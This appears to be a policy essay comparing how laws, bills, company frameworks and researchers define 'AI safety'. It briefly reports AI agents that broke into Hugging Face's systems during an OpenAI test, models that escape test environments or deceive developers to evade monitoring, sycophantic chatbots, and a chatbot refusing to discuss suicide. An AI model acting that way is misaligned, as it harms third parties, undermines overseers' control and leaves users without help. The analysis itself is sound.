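Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said national security had become a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the centre would support innovation.

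The two governments gave different reasons for renaming their institutes, but both institutes kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks. The British institute also looks beyond deliberate attacks and still measures how often models cheat in tests without being asked to. The new names therefore reflect what the governments no longer wanted to be associated with more than what the institutes test.

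### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, contains the enacted text. A catastrophic risk under the Act is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

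- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
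- evades the control of its developer or user

Each condition excludes some serious harms. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year, each in a separate case, the deaths would exceed the threshold but wouldn't come from a single incident. If a model controlling hospital equipment made one mistake that killed 60 patients at once, the incident would be large enough, but the model might not have done anything on the list. A person who made the same mistake would usually be guilty of negligence at most, not murder or assault. The definition therefore probably excludes ordinary malfunctions, which safety engineers have spent decades trying to prevent.

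The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A lawful federal military operation that used a frontier model and killed more than 50 people would therefore not count.

The Act sets an exact threshold for severity but not for likelihood. Britain's radiation rules worked from an acceptable chance of death, whereas a Californian developer has to decide what makes a risk "material". Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The possible harm is 20 times the threshold, but the definition doesn't specify whether that chance is high enough to make the risk material.

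The law leaves much of that judgement to companies. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets its own thresholds and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This duty covers models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day and need further legislation.

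Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not have applied. Even so, it would be hard to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than simply went unnoticed.

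New York has adopted nearly the same approach. Its original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced the act's definition of serious harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the two definitions as the same. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

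Neither state's law is typical of how American states regulate AI. Most state laws and proposals on AI concern bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. States have been regulating those harms without relying on the word "safety".

### Uses and models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of harm but treats them separately. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including the selection of job applicants. The classification depends mainly on what the system is for, so a small program can be high-risk. The Act has other rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

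The *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's AI Act use "systemic" differently. The report uses it for risks that come from widespread use of AI across society, and notes that the Act uses it for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". If one terrorist used one model to make a biological weapon, the Act would treat the danger as systemic, whereas the report would call it malicious use.

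The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths. It includes serious effects on health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A powerful general-purpose model that discriminated on a vast scale could therefore, in principle, also come under the Act's rules for such models. This makes the Act the closest of these texts to the lifecycle definition, though it covers less. For example, it offers little to the people who label training data.

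### Bills before the US Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, it contains no binding federal safety standards.

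Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whether or not the regulator had identified an imminent catastrophe.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs lists threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and complains that companies' models "break out of test environments". The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems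 to describe the Hugging Face break-in well.

The draft would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a company's models gain new abilities. This would give CAISI some of the strongest safety powers in any of the bills, even though its name no longer includes "safety". But most of the draft's measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act shows that a definition can miss the event that inspired it. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, report incidents within 15 days, and obey government orders to slow or stop a system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*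 (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The exception for tests is reasonable because red-teamers shouldn't have to file a report every time they succeed. But that reason no longer applies once a model's actions affect people outside the test. A better exception would cover only incidents whose effects stayed inside the test.

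Some proposals define the danger by what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems able to match or exceed human cognitive performance. The ban would apply to a system before it had harmed anyone, and perhaps even if it never would. This definition is also harder to apply than a count of deaths, because a system may exceed people at mathematics and still fail at simpler tasks.

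### Company frameworks

AI companies had their own definitions before these laws existed. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks usually rely on "if-then" commitments, in which the company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has a dangerous capability. That year, for instance, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

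*Whose Safety?* finds that most of the frameworks have triggers for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. They have none for a model that works worse for one racial group or puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing or employment. *Whose Safety?* also criticises companies for drawing up these documents internally, without involving the people their products affect.

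It identifies two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. The framework from Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. These exceptions show that a company can include discrimination in a safety framework, but not that doing so reduces discrimination, since a committee can review a biased model without fixing it.

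The companies' idea of safety has also influenced the law. California's legislators noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, called this industry best practice, and then made such frameworks compulsory, but only for catastrophic risk. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this approach to regulation. It is efficient because companies already know how to write the documents, but it also let companies help decide which harms they would be accountable for.

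### A hiring tool and a cyberattack

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In one, an employer uses an AI tool that selects 30% of white applicants for interview and 18% of equally qualified Black applicants. In the other, criminals use a frontier model to break into a payment network, causing $2 billion in losses.

The Californian and New York laws don't cover the hiring tool, however many people it rejects. Nobody has died or been seriously injured, and losing the chance of an interview is unlikely to count as property damage. The laws also don't list discrimination among the model behaviours they cover.

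The cyberattack easily exceeds the $1 billion threshold, but whether the laws apply also depends on human supervision. They apply if the criminals give the model a target and leave it to carry out the attack. If the criminals direct and approve each step, the attack probably isn't covered. California's law treats expert help with a biological weapon as dangerous even when a human is in charge, but has no equivalent rule for help with hacking. This gap may matter less before release than afterwards. A model that can help with such an attack may also be able to carry it out alone, so its developer would have reason to assess its hacking skills before release anyway.

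The European law classifies the hiring tool as high-risk because of how it is used, and the model behind the cyberattack as having systemic risk if it is capable enough. Whether the law applies doesn't depend on how much human supervision there is.

| Text | Discriminatory hiring tool | Model used in the cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 edition | Outside its focus | Covered as malicious use |
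| California and New York frontier laws | Not covered | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| EU AI Act | Covered as a high-risk use | Covered if the model has systemic risk |
| Most company frameworks | No trigger, with exceptions at NVIDIA and Cohere | Covered by triggers for offensive cyber operations |
| US employment discrimination law | Covered | Not relevant |

The federal bills are harder to classify. The SAFE AI Act would create liability for "unintended" actions, so liability for the attack would depend on whose intention counted, because the criminals intended it and the developer did not. The hiring tool is far from the main focus of any of the three. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties. An employer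 that bought the hiring tool would be one of them.

The tool may still be illegal, because American law prohibits racial discrimination in employment whether a manager or a program does the selecting. If the tool's maker falsely advertised it as free of bias, consumer protection law might also apply. Product liability law is more useful when software physically injures someone, so it might help the hospital patients more than the job applicants.

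Congress could also regulate the tool under the heading of civil rights. Legisletter's *AI regulation* describes bills by Representative Yvette Clarke, including the AI Civil Rights Act, that would require audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring, housing, credit, health care and policing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists frontier model safety and civil rights as separate priorities for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

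### Whether narrow definitions are clearer

The main argument for a narrow definition is that people can enforce it. A company needs to know before it trains a model whether a law will apply, and a regulator needs to be able to check. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer meets them. The yearly review isn't required to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

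A narrow definition of safety is especially important when a law gives officials drastic powers. An order to shut down a model that millions of people rely on could do a lot of damage. It makes sense to reserve such orders for extreme danger and to deal with a biased hiring tool by correcting it or compensating the applicants.

Even narrow definitions can be unclear. A court can count deaths after an attack, but a developer has to judge the risk beforehand, when it can't know whether 40 people would die or 60. California's definition also uses words such as "material" and "meaningful", which people will interpret differently.

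Discrimination can be easier to measure. In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's selection rate as suspiciously low if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The invented tool selects Black applicants at 18 / 30 = 60% of the rate for white applicants, so it fails. Failing doesn't prove discrimination, since there may be a lawful explanation for the difference, but it gives the employer a reason to look for one. A framework could use a similar trigger, which weakens the claim that only catastrophic dangers can be defined precisely enough for safety rules.

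The better argument for leaving hiring out of a frontier safety law is that employment law already covers it and employment regulators understand it. A second regulator with the same job might cause confusion without protecting anyone.

### Harms without an owner

That argument works only if someone enforces the other law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal outcomes, the kind a biased algorithm is most likely to produce. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they may never find out that software rejected them, and one applicant can't see the pattern across thousands of decisions.

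Other harms may have no suitable law. The requirement for a single incident leaves out damage that builds up gradually, which is how Kasirzadeh thinks a catastrophe could happen. Misinformation that slowly erodes trust in elections may break no discrimination, product or consumer law, and a frontier safety law modelled on California's would not require anyone to assess it.

A narrow federal law could also make matters worse if it prevented states from filling its gaps. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including risk transparency and outside audits. The three main bills now before Congress would all let states keep stronger laws.

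The question could return, because the FRONTIER Act came out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena explains that the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, but left in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as general civil rights, privacy and consumer laws. Under the draft, a state could punish an employer for using a biased hiring tool but might not be able to make the developer of the underlying model test for bias before release, even though only the developer could correct the fault.

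## Hard cases, and whether one term should cover them all

A legislature can divide the harms of AI among several regulators, but anyone who defines AI safety has to decide which harms the term covers. The table shows whether each of six hard cases would be an AI safety problem under each of the four definitions.

| Case | Engineering | Lifecycle | Model-centred | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
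| Workers develop trauma from sorting violent images for an unreleased model | Depends on whether safety covers development as well as use | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot user's mental health declines over a year | Yes, if psychological harm counts and the risk is unacceptable | Yes | Only if tests follow users over time | No, unless such harm adds up to a collapse |
| An insurer dismisses 400 clerks because its AI handles claims well | No | Yes, if losing a job is a harm | No | No |
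| A weapon kills only its intended targets | No | Yes | No, if it does what its developer intended | Only if it kills on a vast scale |
| AI agents damage another company's computers during a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a warning of something worse |
| An advanced system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction | Yes, if that risk is unacceptable | Yes | Only if the danger lies in the model's aims or behaviour | Yes |

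### Where the verdicts differ

Even engineers' definitions differ on whether the data workers' trauma is a safety matter. Under Habli's definition, the harm has to come from the use of AI, which excludes harm to workers while a model is still in development. But the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, covers hazards from design and testing through to disposal, and it aims to protect personnel from occupational illness as well as injury. An engineer who worked to that scope would count the workers' trauma. A model-centred definition gives an odder result, because if the workers' labels teach the model to block violent images, the work that injured them will also improve its safety score.

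Nothing has malfunctioned at the insurer, and customers may even pay less. Harding and Kirk-Giannini name economic harm as a subject for AI safety, so their definition would include research on how to protect the clerks. It would also include a study of unemployment benefits if the study aimed to soften the effects of automation. Their definition is based only on the harm, whereas an engineer deciding whether a risk is acceptable would also consider the lower prices.

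The weapon is a problem only under the lifecycle definition, unless it kills on a vast scale. The Department of Defense standard concerns accidental deaths, which excludes those of intended targets. The standard also defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept. Habli would involve the people affected in that judgement, but armies will not consult their targets. The weapon is also not much like Habli's example of justified harm, the surgeon's incision, because a patient agrees to an operation and expects to benefit from it.

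Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the deaths, since they list warfare by states among the harms that concern AI safety. Counting the deaths as harms doesn't settle whether the army was wrong to use the weapon, because a harm can be justified.

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the agents in the test, whose behaviour resembles the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Military engineers call the risk that a hazard poses during a particular event, such as a test, "event risk". The damage is too small to count under the catastrophe definition, although the test may reveal a danger that would count.

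The engineering definition does not settle whether a small chance of extinction is acceptable. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk of death is then a tenth of the limit behind Britain's 1985 radiation rules for workers. But across 8 billion people the expected number of deaths is 800,000, and either everyone would die or no one would. An engineer who limits each person's risk might accept the system, while one who adds up the expected deaths would not. Habli's definition allows either calculation. Habli also complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats", though nothing in the definition excludes them.

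### Welcome and embarrassing verdicts

Supporters of the engineering definition would welcome the verdict on the test, because their methods require someone to look for hazards before a test begins. The weapon is more awkward for them, since they would have to call it safe when it works perfectly. They can consistently reply that "safe" never meant "good", but most people told that an AI weapon was safe would not take that to mean safe only for the side that fires it.

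The data workers are the best case for the lifecycle definition, because the other definitions mostly overlook them. The clerks are an awkward case for it. If research on unemployment benefits can be AI safety research, so can a good deal of labour economics, and the term then does little to help a funder choose between projects.

People with the model-centred view would also welcome the verdict on the test, since better training is an obvious remedy for agents that attack other companies. The chatbot user is the worst case for their view. All the harm comes through the model's replies, which are what they want to measure, but they could check each one separately and find nothing wrong.

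The catastrophe definition counts extinction as a failure of AI safety, which is the verdict its supporters care about most. But under this definition, the July attack on Hugging Face was not itself a failure of AI safety, even if it was a warning. The same would be true if the agents had wiped a hospital's records and ten patients had died.

### How the meaning of safety has grown

Much of this disagreement is about which harms count, and the usual answer has broadened over time. Fearnley and Habli call this concept creep and distinguish two directions. Horizontal creep adds new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertical creep adds milder harm of a kind already covered.

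They cite Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example of horizontal creep, because it once listed a system's influence on democracy and "systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. The vertical creep concerns mental health. Safety engineers already dealt with trauma and severe stress, but researchers now also test how chatbots affect mood and loneliness.

Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this growth to the technology. The engineers who wrote safety procedures for nuclear power stations dealt with closed systems whose possible failures were well understood. A chatbot can adapt to one person's worries while talking to millions of others. Concern for vulnerable people also lowers the threshold, because a remark that mildly annoys most adults may seriously hurt a depressed teenager.

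Existential risk fits the theory less well than injustice does. Extinction would consist of deaths, which safety engineers have always tried to prevent, so it looks more like an old harm on a much larger scale than a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes humanity losing the ability to direct its own future. That loss is a new kind of harm, but grouping it with extinction doesn't make extinction a new kind too.

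The direction in which the meaning crept also depends on whether the history starts with safety engineers or with the people who feared superintelligence. Fearnley and Habli support their account with quotations from governments, researchers and laws, but don't count how often people used the word in each sense. The quotations are good evidence that the broad meanings exist, but weaker evidence about which meanings came first or how quickly they spread.

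Broadening a word's meaning can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore, and a developer who looks for many kinds of harm is more likely to notice how one leads to another. But a broader meaning can also make severe harm seem ordinary. Fearnley and Habli warn that the word "safety" may become useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but they also warn that a definition limited to traditional safety science may miss many of AI's real effects.

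### Admitting psychological harm but not systemic harm

Of the newer harms, Fearnley, Habli and eight colleagues would add psychological harm to the engineers' list but leave out systemic harm, in their paper *Risk of What?*

Their main reason is that an engineer has to identify a risk, analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable. Damage to democracy may take decades and depend on elections, culture and the economy, and no test of a model's outputs will reveal it. Psychological harm is easier to study because clinicians can already measure distress.

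They also cite a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defined harm as "physical or psychological" after evidence linked social media to depression and eating disorders. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used similar words in its ban on manipulative systems.

They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This doesn't make every irritating chatbot unsafe, because the risk still has to be unacceptable. A system can also cause this harm even when all its outputs are correct. For example, they describe an automated assistant that telephones patients in Britain's National Health Service. If it handled every simple case, clinicians might see only difficult ones and burn out sooner.

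They adapt a method called bow-tie analysis to show that engineers could handle such risks. The analyst writes an unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, in the middle of a diagram. The left side lists possible causes, such as poor monitoring, and measures that might stop them from leading to the event, such as more testing by people who try to provoke abuse. The right side lists the consequences and measures that would limit the damage, such as a cap on how long a child can use the chatbot.

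The diagram would help a developer plan, but it doesn't show how likely the distress is or how much of it people should accept. It also suits a single abusive message better than a slow decline, which has no obvious event to put in the middle.

Psychological and systemic harm are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. Its own examples of psychological harm include people whom poorly designed systems falsely accused of owing money, and families whom such systems denied care. Someone denied a loan because of their race may be just as distressed. If engineers count that distress as harm, they have to ask what caused it, and discrimination may be the cause even though the proposal doesn't list it as a harm.

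Fearnley and colleagues treat safe AI as one part of ethical AI, which also covers social, political and economic harm. They would put the chatbot user's decline under safety and the clerks' lost wages under ethics. If a clerk became depressed after losing their job, the depression could fall under safety.

### Affective safety

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a separate term for emotional harm, "affective safety", which covers risks that exist, or take the form they do, because humans have emotions. A system is affectively unsafe if it infers, optimises for or influences people's emotional states and this causes harm in normal use.

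They describe several ways this can happen. A person's feelings may gradually come to reflect what a system rewards instead of what the person used to care about. Software that reads emotions may misjudge whole groups, for instance by attributing sadness to women and anger to men in identical situations. A chatbot may also damage a user's relationships, which can harm people who have never used it. If the chatbot always takes the user's side, the user may become less willing to make up after a quarrel, which hurts the user's partner.

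The proposal is most useful for harm that builds up over time. If each evening's conversation lowered a user's wellbeing by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, a tester who examined one conversation would find no measurable harm, but the user would lose 30 points over 300 evenings. As with the phishing email, the evidence isn't in the text that the tester sees.

Training can make this worse. Developers often train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies, and raters tend to prefer warmth and agreement. Those ratings don't measure how a year of agreement affects someone. Ifländer and colleagues add that few of the 144 open safety datasets in one review covered emotional harm.

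As evidence of damage, they cite an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had suffered bad outcomes. The chatbots were sycophantic in over 70% of their messages, and they encouraged or helped with violence in a third of the conversations that involved violent thoughts. The researchers chose users who had already come to harm, so the figures don't show how often chatbots hurt people in general.

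China's interim rules for AI services that imitate people require "emotional boundaries" and measures against overdependence, whereas the EU's AI Act mentions emotions explicitly only in its rules on emotion-recognition systems, which it bans in workplaces and schools with some exceptions. Many laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that disclosure helps much, because knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't stop someone from becoming attached to it.

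Their definition has two weaknesses. Nearly every harm, including the loss of a job, would be different if people had no emotions, so the boundary is less clear than it looks. The definition also counts harm that the person doesn't recognise. There is good reason for this, since a dependent user may feel content, but it makes a damaged user hard to distinguish from one who has only changed. Researchers would need evidence besides the user's report, such as whether the user still sees friends.

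### The case for narrower or separate terms

People object to a broad meaning of "AI safety" for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a separate name for preventing extinction because he believes people should think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti in 2024 that it is better to name the exact concern, so someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti himself objects that the remit would be unmanageable.

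John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, criticised the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 for stretching "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024), Tasioulas calls the result "a highly unstructured list of concerns" that someone still has to turn into regulation. Fearnley and Habli cite Tasioulas, alongside Albergotti, as a critic of broad definitions. But in the full comment, published in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Tasioulas also calls the focus on existential risk "unduly restrictive", so the request was for a clearer list, not one limited to extinction.

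Precision is the best of these arguments. Voters can't check whether a minister has kept a promise to make AI safe, but they can more easily hold the minister to a promise to reduce fraud by voice cloning. But this is a reason to name the harm, whatever the broader term means, and someone who follows Aguirre's advice about deepfakes hardly needs the word "safety".

The political argument is that disputes over bias will damage work on less divisive dangers. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that a broad definition would mix content moderation, which is inherently political, with the prevention of biological attacks. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Earlier that year, Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and Albergotti reports that advocates feared such incidents would hurt the whole movement.

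Something like this did happen, according to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. But the argument depends on the narrower subject staying out of politics. Proposals to slow or ban the development of superintelligence are already political, and would be under any name. Alondra Nelson also points out that some of the broader concerns, including young people's mental health and fraud against older people, have support in both parties.

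Yudkowsky says most people who study AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk, and he guesses that they broaden words partly to undermine efforts to prevent extinction. Nelson thinks the recent change has been to narrow the definition. Neither offers much evidence about what the other side wants, and a definition can be good or bad whatever its proposers' motives.

Dividing the work among specialists is a practical answer to Albergotti's worry about an unmanageable remit. The Department of Defense standard applies one method to many kinds of hazard but doesn't make its safety engineers responsible for fire protection or occupational health. It calls for the specialists to coordinate, because a measure that solves one group's problem may create a hazard for another. AI safety measures can conflict in the same way. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may avoid giving dangerous advice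 but leave a desperate user with nobody to talk to. Someone has to notice such conflicts, however many agencies share the work.

### The case for one term

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the problems overlap too much to separate. They argue that some catastrophic risks are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. If AI could permanently deprive people of political power by undermining democracy, research on misinformation is relevant to catastrophe. They want researchers who study deception by AI to use the work on misinformation, and researchers who study abusive language to follow research into how models work internally.

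The argument extends beyond the lifecycle definition. They object to any separate discipline for existential risk, so giving that work its own name wouldn't satisfy them.

When harms share a cause, the people working on them have a good reason to work together. Tests that follow a chatbot over hundreds of conversations could help both a psychologist worried about dependence and a company worried that its model manipulates people. But the data workers need counselling and better contracts, and research on deceptive models will not provide either. The overlap is strongest for harms that come from a model's behaviour and much weaker for harms from employment or the supply chain. This is a particular problem for the lifecycle definition, which covers all of these harms.

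The other argument for one term is that the definition of safety affects whose harm gets attention. If extinction counts as safety and surveillance counts as something else, an official responsible for safety may feel entitled to ignore surveillance. Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, complained that the Bletchley summit's focus on extinction, terrorism and cybersecurity meant governments were ignoring a decade of research on existing AI. *Whose Safety?* raises a similar concern about harm to Black people, which researchers usually describe as bias.

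A shared label removes one excuse for neglect, but it can't make people treat every harm equally. An institute could include surveillance in its definition of safety and still spend its whole budget on weapons. The label might even make that neglect harder to see, because the institute could truthfully report that it spent all the money on AI safety.

A broad label can also attract causes that have little to do with preventing harm. Tech Policy Press gives the example of American limits on China's access to advanced chips. These were mostly about competition between the two countries, but once people spoke of an AI arms race, the limits came to count as a safety measure too. That may help build a coalition, but its members may later discover that they wanted different things.

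### Three practical proposals

One possible compromise is to keep "AI safety" as an umbrella term and name its parts, such as existential safety and affective safety. Another is to use separate terms for separate aims. A third is to keep the term but require anyone who uses it to state which harms, people and lifecycle stage they mean. Each option would change papers, safety cases and laws differently.

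| Proposal | A research paper | A safety case | A law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One umbrella term with named parts | Names its branch, such as affective safety | Argues for each branch separately and checks for conflicts | Has a chapter for each branch, with its own thresholds |
| Separate terms for separate aims | Drops "AI safety" and names its aim, such as fair lending | Covers accidents only, and leaves fairness to another document | Becomes several laws, such as one on catastrophe and one on civil rights |
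| A duty to state the scope | Gives the harm, the people and the stage in its abstract | Gives them in its main claim and lists what it leaves out | Sets a minimum scope and bans unexplained claims that a product is safe |

Dividing AI safety into named parts would let specialists find the right papers without leaving the field. Researchers once spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety, but *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* objects that these terms assumed extinction was a distant threat. They also grouped AI ethics with work on self-driving cars, although the two had little in common. It is better to name the parts by type of harm than by when the harm is expected. The parts will still overlap, since an abusive chatbot that treats women worse than men raises questions of both emotional harm and fairness.

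Separate terms would be clearest for harms that already have their own experts and laws, such as discrimination in lending. They would help less with the chatbot user, whose slow decline fits neither medical malpractice nor online abuse very well. They also suit safety cases poorly. Habli considers it "counterproductive" to assess safety without fairness, because a measure that protects one group may burden another. Suppose a hospital makes its diagnostic tool safer by having it refuse uncertain cases. If the tool is less certain about patients with darker skin, they will wait longer for a diagnosis. A safety case that left fairness to another document could omit this delay.

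New terms don't reliably keep their meanings, either. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger recalls a researcher who recently claimed to work on alignment, not "crazy" safety. Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is only one conversation, but it fits the field's longer history of changing its names.

A duty to state the scope of "safety" would work with any vocabulary. It builds on a suggestion by Fearnley and Habli, who ask researchers, companies and policymakers to be explicit about what they mean by safety. They also want anyone who writes a safety case to explain why they chose to consider some harms, and for whom they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

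For a companion chatbot, a developer might claim that "the risk of serious depression in adults who use this product daily for up to six months is acceptable". The safety case would then list what the claim doesn't cover, including children, longer use, the user's family and the workers who labelled the training data. A regulator could see that nobody had studied children. Under the same rule, the weapon's maker would have to write "safe for the soldiers who operate it", which would make the claim less confusing.

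The reactions to the Bletchley summit show why this would be useful. Tasioulas thought its declaration used "safety" too broadly, and Mittelstadt thought the summit defined it too narrowly. Both had a point, because the declaration mentioned human rights while the summit concentrated on the most advanced models. If the governments had stated which harms they would act on, and for whom, the two could have argued about that choice instead.

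A safety claim about a general-purpose model should name the use as well as the harm, the people and the stage. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* compares AI safety to "laptop safety", which makes little sense until we know what someone is doing with the laptop. The claim should also identify who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, since a company and its customers may disagree.

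Some researchers would struggle to comply. A team studying how models store facts may not know which harm, if any, its work will prevent. It should be free to write that, and a funder would learn more from that than from a vague reference to safety. The rule would be more burdensome for small companies if regulators expected a long document for every minor product, but a paragraph would be enough for a tool that sorts holiday photographs.

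The more serious weakness is that a company could state its scope honestly and still leave out the worst harm. The maker of the healthcare algorithm could truthfully have claimed only that it predicted costs accurately. Openness helps when a customer or regulator can refuse a product whose scope is too narrow, but a patient usually can't. Lawmakers would therefore need to set a minimum scope for each kind of product, specifying which harms and which people no company may leave out.
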